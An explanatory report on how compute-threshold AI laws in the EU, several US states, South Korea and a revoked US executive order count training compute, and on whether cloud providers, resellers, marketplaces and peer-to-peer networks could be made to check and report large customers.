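# Applying compute-threshold AI regulation to cloud, marketplace and peer-to-peer providers of computing capacity

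## What is a compute threshold, and who supplies the computing capacity?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which extra legal duties apply, such as reporting to a regulator or testing an AI model for dangerous abilities. "Compute" means computing capacity, or the amount of computation done with it. Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable AI models can measure few things early, and several have chosen to count the arithmetic operations used in training.

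Most of these laws put the duties on the developer, the organisation that trains the model, but much of the computation runs on hardware that someone else owns. Developers rent chips from large clouds, from firms that sublet capacity they rent themselves, and from marketplaces that list other people's machines. A few projects pool hardware from many separate owners. Whether a law written for developers can or should apply to these suppliers depends on how it counts computation and who controls the machines.

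### From chips to operations

Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is, for example, a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, whereas FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

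Laws set thresholds for both total computation and computing speed. A training threshold applies to a model and is based on the total computation used to train it. A capacity threshold is based on the speed of the hardware that someone owns, rents or supplies, regardless of what runs on it.

One multiplication connects the two:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time

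Nvidia lists the peak speed of its H100 data-centre chip at 16-bit precision, a number format common in training, as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with an asterisk. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, the starred figures assume "sparsity" (the chip skips multiplications by zero) and halve without it. Ordinary training does not benefit from this, so the peak to use is 989 trillion, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, one H100 running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) performs 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

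Dividing the legal thresholds by that figure gives the number of chips. The three most important thresholds are 10^23 FLOP (part of the European Commission's test for a "general-purpose" model), 10^25 (the EU's presumption of "systemic risk") and 10^26 (the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula to convert operations into rental cost, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

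| Training compute | H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 33 | 70,000 | $0.1–0.2 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,300 | 7 million | $11–21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 33,000 | 70 million | $105–211 million |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, provides figures for checking the formula against a real training run. It puts the compute budget for the largest model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, on up to about 16,000 H100s that achieved 38–43% of their peak speed. With 16,384 chips each sustaining 400 trillion FLOP/s, the formula gives 67 days of uninterrupted running. A second method, which requires no knowledge of the hardware, multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, and then by six, roughly the number of operations per parameter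 per token. Meta's planning figures of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens give 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, within about 5% of the stated budget. Only the developer has the inputs for the second method, so a supplier has to work from chips and hours.

The 40% is an assumption, and the number of chips needed is sensitive to it. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reached 56% of peak on H100s. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training, the long first phase of training on bulk data, on the H800. That chip has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 2,300 chips at 56% of peak and about 8,700 at 15%. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) also count every operation equally, whatever the number format. An H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast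 as 16-bit, so a developer who trains in 8-bit could reach the same threshold with half the chips, if the share of peak stayed the same.

The revoked US order also set a capacity threshold, which *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (Harned) describes as a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s in a single data centre with fast internal networking. That is about 101,000 H100s, which would pass the training threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% of peak. But 33,000 H100s, a third as many, would also pass it in 90 days, and a cluster well above the capacity threshold may be used only to answer users' questions and never to train a large model. The two thresholds therefore cover different things. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) illustrates how far they can diverge, since the largest site of December 2025 could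 have repeated the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times in a month.

The difference between a capacity threshold and a training threshold is even larger for the supplier. A firm that rents out chips knows how many it has rented and how fast they are, which is all it needs to apply a capacity threshold. To apply a training threshold, it would need to know what the customer ran, for how long, and what the customer ran on anyone else's machines. A customer can split one run among three suppliers, each of which sees a third of it. Some laws include an aggregation rule, which adds up several smaller amounts before comparing the total with the threshold, but someone still has to see all the parts to add them.

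Even a developer who can see all the compute it used must decide what to count. The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to produce private synthetic data (training text generated by another model), even for samples the developer discarded. It excludes compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, and training a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. The estimate must be accurate within 30%, so a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25.

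A cloud provider that added up a customer's chip-hours would probably overstate the training compute of any one model several times over. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Most of the rest went on experiments, data generation and unreleased models. The estimates cover only three companies and measure spending rather than operations.

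### Is compute a good stand-in for capability?

Regulators count the operations used in training as a proxy for what a model can do, and so for the harm it could cause. The reasons for using this measure are largely practical. A developer has to plan a large run in advance, so it knows the approximate total before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, since cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which could not afford to reach it. Capability tests do worse on each of these points. They need a finished model and have no agreed method, and a developer can tune a model to do badly on a known test.

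Training compute also correlates with how well models perform. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared models' scores on two sets of hard questions with their estimated training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, most models below 10^24 FLOP barely beat guessing, and above that level scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in the MATH test, the gain was about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more noise. The comparison leaves out many of the best models because their makers publish too little to estimate their training compute.

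The main objection is that the relation between compute and capability changes over time. The same data show newer models outperforming older ones of equal compute. *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that better methods and data cut the compute needed to reach a given capability to about a third each year. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two years later. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was the best openly available pre-trained model of its day and used a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.

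Computation used after pre-training makes training compute an even weaker guide to capability. Until 2024 most developers used perhaps a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, the later phase that refines the model's behaviour. Reasoning models then began to use post-training to learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably beat its predecessor at coding and search with less training compute in total. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any model before it, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. On Epoch AI's composite capability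 index, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Part of that gain comes from inference, the computation a model uses when it runs, for example to generate long chains of reasoning or many attempts at one problem. Training thresholds do not count this computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code do not address inference. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, creates another gap because, under the Commission's guidelines, the large model's training compute does not count toward the small model's total.

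Training compute holds up better as a proxy than the GPT-5 episode alone would suggest. Epoch AI read that episode as temporary, with OpenAI first scaling up a new phase that took less compute, and expected the next generation to need more again. The amount of hardware, at least, has grown. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A fixed threshold is harder to defend. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then, a threshold that once singled out frontier models would cover many models and miss equally capable ones trained with less compute.

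Most defenders of compute thresholds accept this and propose a more limited use for them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and would revise it regularly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone. The Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*) but keeps it as the best approach for now. A compute threshold seems defensible as a first filter for deciding who gets a closer look, but it is a weak measure of danger. This matters for suppliers because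 a duty to refuse service needs firmer grounds than a duty to keep records.

### Five kinds of supplier

The largest developers do not hold most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of operating capacity at 10–15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably had less than half. The remaining capacity is enough to cross every threshold in the table above many times over, and users get access to it in several ways.

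*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) defines a compute provider as a firm that makes computing resources available for developing and running AI, including firms that supply only themselves. The definition suits companies with buildings and contracts, but it fits less well further down the following list, which is ordered from the most control over the hardware to the least.

| Supplier | Who owns the chips | Who signs with the developer | Who can cut the developer off |
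|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | The developer, or a firm that leases to it | No outside supplier of computing | Only the developer itself |
| Cloud provider | Usually the provider | The provider | The provider |
| Reseller | The cloud provider behind it | The reseller | The reseller; the cloud provider can cut off the reseller |
| Compute marketplace | Many separate hosts | Usually the platform, on standard terms | The platform; each host for its own machines |
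| Peer-to-peer network | Many separate hosts | Often nobody | Each host for its own machines; no one for the whole |

A developer with its own data centre supplies its own computing capacity. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, runs Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described it in November 2026 as the world's largest AI data centre. Because the company trains on its own computers, no outside provider can verify it as a customer or suspend its account. Heim and colleagues worry that a firm might avoid the duties placed on providers by labelling its use internal, and want the rules to cover that case. Some developers only partly supply themselves. Z.ai owns some equipment and leases some, according to Denain and Wu, but relies mainly on outside services for its research and training.

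A cloud provider rents out hardware that it operates, a service that legal texts call Infrastructure as a Service. Building a large cluster costs so much up front that many developers prefer to rent. MiniMax, for example, used only cloud services for its research and development compute. Heim and colleagues list Amazon Web Services, a familiar cloud provider, among the "hyperscalers", the handful of companies that run computing at the largest scale. Most proposals for supplier duties start with clouds because one company runs the machines, holds the contract, sends the bill and can end the service. Heim and colleagues leave out services that offer only a ready-made model, because their customers cannot train models of their choice on the hardware.

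When a developer rents through a reseller, those powers are split between two companies. The reseller rents capacity from a cloud provider and rents it on to the developer, so the cloud provider's customer is the reseller, and the developer's name may appear only in the reseller's records. If the cloud provider objects to one developer's run, it may have to either press the reseller to stop it or suspend the reseller's whole account. The same company can be both a cloud provider and a reseller. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers, but in 2025 it also rented capacity from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, and it was acting as a reseller wherever it sold that capacity on.

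A compute marketplace owns few or no chips. It matches customers with hosts, who own the hardware and may be data-centre firms or people with a few spare machines. On Vast.ai in 2025, for example, hosts listed machines at their own prices and customers paid through the platform. The platform's operator can close a customer's account and knows which hosts that customer has rented from. A host can withdraw its own machines, but it has little idea who is using them or what the same customer is running elsewhere. This matters even at the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which a customer could reach by renting the equivalent of 33 H100s for 90 days from a few small hosts.

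In a peer-to-peer compute network, hosts contribute hardware under shared software rules, with little or no central operator. A well-known example is Bittensor, which rewards contributors with its own digital token and which groups have used to train models jointly. Somebody usually directs a given training run, and that coordinator can often exclude a host whose work is bad. A host that objects to the project can disconnect, but it is harder for it to cut off the coordinator, because the run continues on the other hosts. There may be no contract to terminate or account to suspend, and contributors may know one another only by the cryptographic keys that identify them to the software.

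## Who has to comply with compute-threshold laws today?

Developers are almost the only ones who have to comply with compute-threshold laws today. None of the main laws makes a firm responsible for a customer's training run merely because it rented out the chips. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also covered the owners of very large computing clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

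| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Who carries the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Model provider | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notice within two weeks, risk assessment, incident reports, security | Model provider | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
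| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework from large firms | Frontier developer | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Large frontier developer | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP plus two other conditions | Risk assessment, incident-response system | AI business operator | In force since 22 January 2026; grace period on fines |
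| US Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Developer | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Report of location and capacity | Whoever acquires, builds or possesses the cluster | Revoked 20 January 2025 |

### The European Union's two thresholds

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning the body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Running the machines does not make a compute provider a "provider" in this sense.

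The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do and gives no compute figure. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines added one, which is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text. The figure is only an indicator, so the definition excludes a model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech, and it covers an unusually versatile model below the threshold. The Commission chose 10^23 because models with about a billion parameters typically take that much, and the eight models it worked through ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Epoch AI had by then identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

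At this level, the model provider has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty but not the other two.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to health, safety, security or rights. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold, which will often be before training begins. The notice gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, its duties continue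 while the Commission decides, and it cannot use safeguards it has added as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

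Where the chips are located doesn't affect who has to comply. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in France has to comply but, at least on the Commission's reading of who is a provider, one that rents chips in Finland for a model it never offers or uses in Europe does not.

### What the EU counts as training compute

The guidelines define training compute in two ways, so the same model can have a different total under each. For the 10^23 test, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, it counts the cumulative total, which also includes work such as generating synthetic data.

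Suppose a developer uses 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 0.6 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic text, of which it keeps the best tenth. Discarded samples count too, so the total is 10.1 × 10^24, just over the threshold. Counting only the samples it kept would give 8.75 × 10^24. If the developer made the synthetic data public, it could leave out the compute used to generate it, because that data would be hard to tell from other public data, and the total would be 8.6 × 10^24.

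A developer can also cross the threshold by merging models. When it combines the weights (the trained parameters) of existing models into a new one, it has to add up the compute used for each. Two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, neither of which triggers the presumption, merge into one of 1.2 × 10^25. If the two were trained on different clouds, neither provider would have billed for a run above the threshold.

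Developers also do not have to count the compute used by auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during fine-tuning, or the repeated calculations that some training software performs to save memory. An estimate based on chip-hours includes those repeated calculations, so it will be too high unless someone corrects for them.

The Commission lets developers estimate compute from either chips and hours or parameters and tokens, provided they record their assumptions. Because it permits an error of 30%, the actual figure could still reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold unless the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

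A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the firm cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. On the assumptions used earlier (H100 chips, 90 days, 40% of peak speed), reaching the first figure takes about 1,100 chips and reaching the second takes about 11, a number a customer could easily rent from a marketplace.

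The Commission does not appear to have revised any of this. In May 2026 the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had the version dated 18 July 2025. A Mondaq update gives the date as 18 July 2026, which appears to be an error. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the changes described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mainly concern high-risk systems, new prohibitions and enforcement. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold on its own. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, with tens of models about to exceed the threshold, and that it had made no commitment. Its scientific panel, which advises on enforcement,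 met on 23 November to plan its first work on evaluations and several kinds of risk, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold.

### California, New York and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The duties apply to a "frontier developer", meaning one that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

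Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The revenue test adds up revenue, rather than compute, across a developer and its affiliates. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controller with it. A small laboratory owned by a large cloud company would therefore have the heavier duties, but the cloud company's rental business would not take on any.

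New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure, but nobody has to comply with it until 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also had a cost test, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute, which the EU's way of counting compute would mostly leave out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that bring it close to California's law. The act requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

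No federal statute overrides either law. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can displace laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described states on 2 December as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

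Congress may change this in 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from adding duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A new federal law would not necessarily apply to suppliers of computing capacity. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train above 10^26 operations, as did a Utah bill that died in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast,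 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. A government decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The decree adds two conditions that the EU and the American states do not have: the system must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. An operator whose system meets the threshold and both conditions has to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

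The Act's "AI business operators" are firms that develop and supply AI, and firms that build products or services on AI that others supply. A company that only rents out chips does neither. The Act treats data centres as an industry for the government to promote. Even for firms the Act covers, the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

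### The American order that reached cluster owners

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilisation, to require reports to the Department of Commerce. One requirement applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to report their training activities, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of safety tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.

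The other requirement applied to computing clusters, regardless of any particular model. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. The interim definition covered machines in one data centre that met the capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second and were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The definition suited a cloud provider with one huge site but fit other suppliers badly. A marketplace whose hosts owned 200,000 H100s spread over many buildings would have had nothing to report, and neither would any host with fewer than about 101,000 of them in one place. A peer-to-peer network running over ordinary internet connections would have fallen outside the definition on link speed alone. A reseller that leases a whole cluster arguably possesses it, but the order did not settle whether the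 owner, the tenant or both should report.

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, published a proposed rule to make the reporting permanent. American companies would have had to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above 10^20 operations per second, including those they planned for the next six months. The proposal raised the minimum link speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. It also required owners to calculate computing speed without sparsity, because counting sparsity would have halved the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to pass either threshold.

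Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never issued a final rule.

### Do any provisions reach a supplier?

The clearest provision for computing providers is in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which never became law. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to find out who a customer was and whether it meant to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's training run. The bill defined a cluster using the federal order's figure of 10^20 operations per second. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. SB 53, the successor he signed a year later, places no duty on cluster operators.

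SB 1047 also made suppliers' prices part of the legal test. According to the California Assembly analysis, a model had to pass 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices to be covered. A run of exactly 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, so a model just over the compute threshold would not have been covered if the average price was below about $1.43 per H100-hour.

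The EU's guidelines exclude more suppliers from these duties than one might expect. If a company pays a contractor to develop a model and then markets it, the company is the provider, not the contractor. A site that hosts the finished model for download is not the provider either. When many parties train a model together, the duties usually fall on the coordinator. Cloud companies that build their own models, as Google does, have duties under these laws as developers rather than as suppliers of computing.

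Some of the developer's duties will still affect suppliers through their contracts. Providers of models with systemic risk must secure both the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Commission treats a serious security breach of that infrastructure as a reportable incident. A developer that rents chips can meet this duty only if its supplier agrees to certain protections and reports breaches to it. The technical documentation must also state the compute, training time and energy used for the model, and the developer may need the supplier's records for the energy figure. A large cloud can negotiate such terms, but a marketplace with standard terms and hundreds of hosts will find it much harder. The duty may therefore push the largest developers towards big clouds, even though it places no obligation on marketplaces.

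Article 25 of the AI Act comes closer to a direct duty. A firm that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act's preamble lists services for model training as an example, so a cloud provider might be covered, although nobody has yet tested whether supplying bare computing capacity is enough. The duty depends on the system's purpose, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

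Rules aimed at compute suppliers themselves have mainly been export controls, including a US rule of November 2026, and proposals for cloud providers to check their customers.

Leaving suppliers out makes the thresholds harder to enforce. In November 2026 three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what model providers declare about themselves. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about compute use. A cloud provider's billing records would be an obvious place to start, but the power in Article 91 of the AI Act to demand documents about a general-purpose model applies only to the model's provider. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took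 twice that, the firm that billed it for the chip-hours has no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

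## What would it mean to make cloud providers check and report their customers?

Governments often make private firms do part of their enforcement. Airlines must check who their passengers are and turn some away, telecoms firms in some countries must keep records of what their customers do, and banks must watch for money laundering. Scholars call these firms regulatory intermediaries. Governments usually choose them because they already deal with the people the state wants to regulate. Cloud providers already do a little of this work, because the law requires them to report child sexual abuse material.

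Heim and colleagues argue that making cloud providers check and report their customers would suit AI. Developers have growing reasons to omit information from their reports, but a cloud provider has its own record of how much computing capacity each customer uses. Each provider also serves several AI firms, and far fewer clouds can support the largest training runs than there are banks, so a regulator would deal with few companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, add that a provider can cut off rented capacity at any moment, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip.

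One weakness is that many of the cloud providers best placed to check AI developers are developers themselves, or have a close partnership with one, as Microsoft has had with OpenAI. Unlike an airline, which gains little by letting a banned passenger board, a cloud provider that enforces a rule strictly may lose one of its biggest customers, so somebody would have to supervise the providers too.

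### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim want the US government to make compute providers run "know-your-customer" (KYC) checks, which would require them to verify who a customer is before serving it. The idea comes from banking, but here it would apply to very few customers because the duty would start at a threshold of total compute. They suggested setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly. Only a handful of models would have reached it then. The provider would work out each customer's total from the chip-hours on its bills and start the checks before the customer crossed the threshold.

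For each of these customers, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner (a person who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it). The customer would describe in general terms how it planned to use the capacity and, where relevant, give details of anyone it sublet to. The provider would check the answers against government registers and sanctions lists, and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include money of unclear origin, large data flows to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. Egan and Heim also mention that checks on legal identity could stop an AI system from renting computers for itself.

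Chip-hours seem good enough for this purpose. A customer's total overstates the training compute of any one model, but the error does little harm if it only leads to an identity check on a company already spending millions of dollars. It would do much more harm if it forced the provider to refuse service.

Evasion is a harder problem, because a developer can break a run into smaller projects or spread it over several names and several clouds. One provider can probably spot a customer with several accounts, since it already looks for people who dodge its terms of service. Catching a customer who uses several clouds would require competitors to share information, which US antitrust law may restrict, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. They expect the scheme to work at first because most large clouds are American, but think other governments will need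 to adopt similar standards in the longer term, since developers could otherwise rent elsewhere.

### Securing, recording, verifying, enforcing

Heim and colleagues, with Egan among them, widened the proposal a year later. They describe four roles that a compute provider could take on.

A provider secures AI systems by protecting customers' models and data from theft, for example by guarding the building and keeping customers' work separate on shared machines. Cloud providers already do much of this for business reasons, and Heim and colleagues think the usual measures would stop opportunists but not a well-resourced expert attacker.

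Record keeping means storing information on who used how much capacity and when. If an AI system caused serious harm, investigators could use these records to trace who trained it. The provider doesn't have to analyse anything, and it already holds most of the information for billing.

Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to compare what a customer claims with what the customer actually does. If a customer says it is training several small models, each below a reporting threshold, the provider would check whether the usage fits that claim or looks more like one large run. Providers can probably tell training from other work without reading a customer's code, but they can't currently determine finer details.

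A provider enforces a rule when it limits or refuses service. For example, it might withhold capacity for a run above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. A provider could hand over its records only in answer to a warrant, or it could have to report every large training run without being asked. The difference matters a great deal to customers, because routine reporting would give the government a running list of who is training what.

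### What the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that seems to be the closest any government has come to applying this idea to AI training (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The rule combined two presidential orders with different aims. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed Commerce to propose rules making cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Its targets were foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added duties concerning resellers and AI training.

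The proposal covered any Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) product, meaning a service that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. This included free trials, virtual servers that share a machine, and whole machines rented to a single customer. A US provider was any "US person" offering such a product. American resellers therefore had the same duties as the cloud providers whose services they resold, although they could adopt those providers' procedures. The proposal placed no duties on foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

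Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. It first had to find out whether a customer and all of its beneficial owners were US persons, in which case the account fell outside the rule. For a foreign customer, the provider had to collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account, and verify the customer's identity, from documents or by other means, before opening the account. The programme had to say what would happen if verification failed. Providers had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify their programmes to Commerce every year.

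None of this depended on how much computing a customer bought, which is the main difference from Egan and Heim's scheme. A student in Brazil who rented a small server for a website would have been checked, while an American company renting 33,000 H100s would not. This makes sense for hacking, since an attacker may need only one cheap server, but it fits AI training badly. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to American customers who use capacity on the scale of the leading models.

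The duty to report AI training was separate from the identity checks. A provider had to file a report within 15 days whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by avoiding the facts. The report had to name the customer and estimate the number of operations, the start and end dates, and the chips used. It also had to describe how the model's weights were protected and any thefts of weights in the previous four years. Commerce gave four examples of reportable transactions. In one, an American company invests in a foreign firm and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the firm will use them to train such a model. In another, an American company trains a model for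 a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, and the company, not the building's owner, has to report.

This duty would have applied however small a provider's share of a training run. If a foreign developer split one run among three American cloud providers, each provider that knew what the customer was doing would have had to report it. The knowledge requirement would have been the main limit here, because a provider that sees only a third of a run may mistake it for a smaller project.

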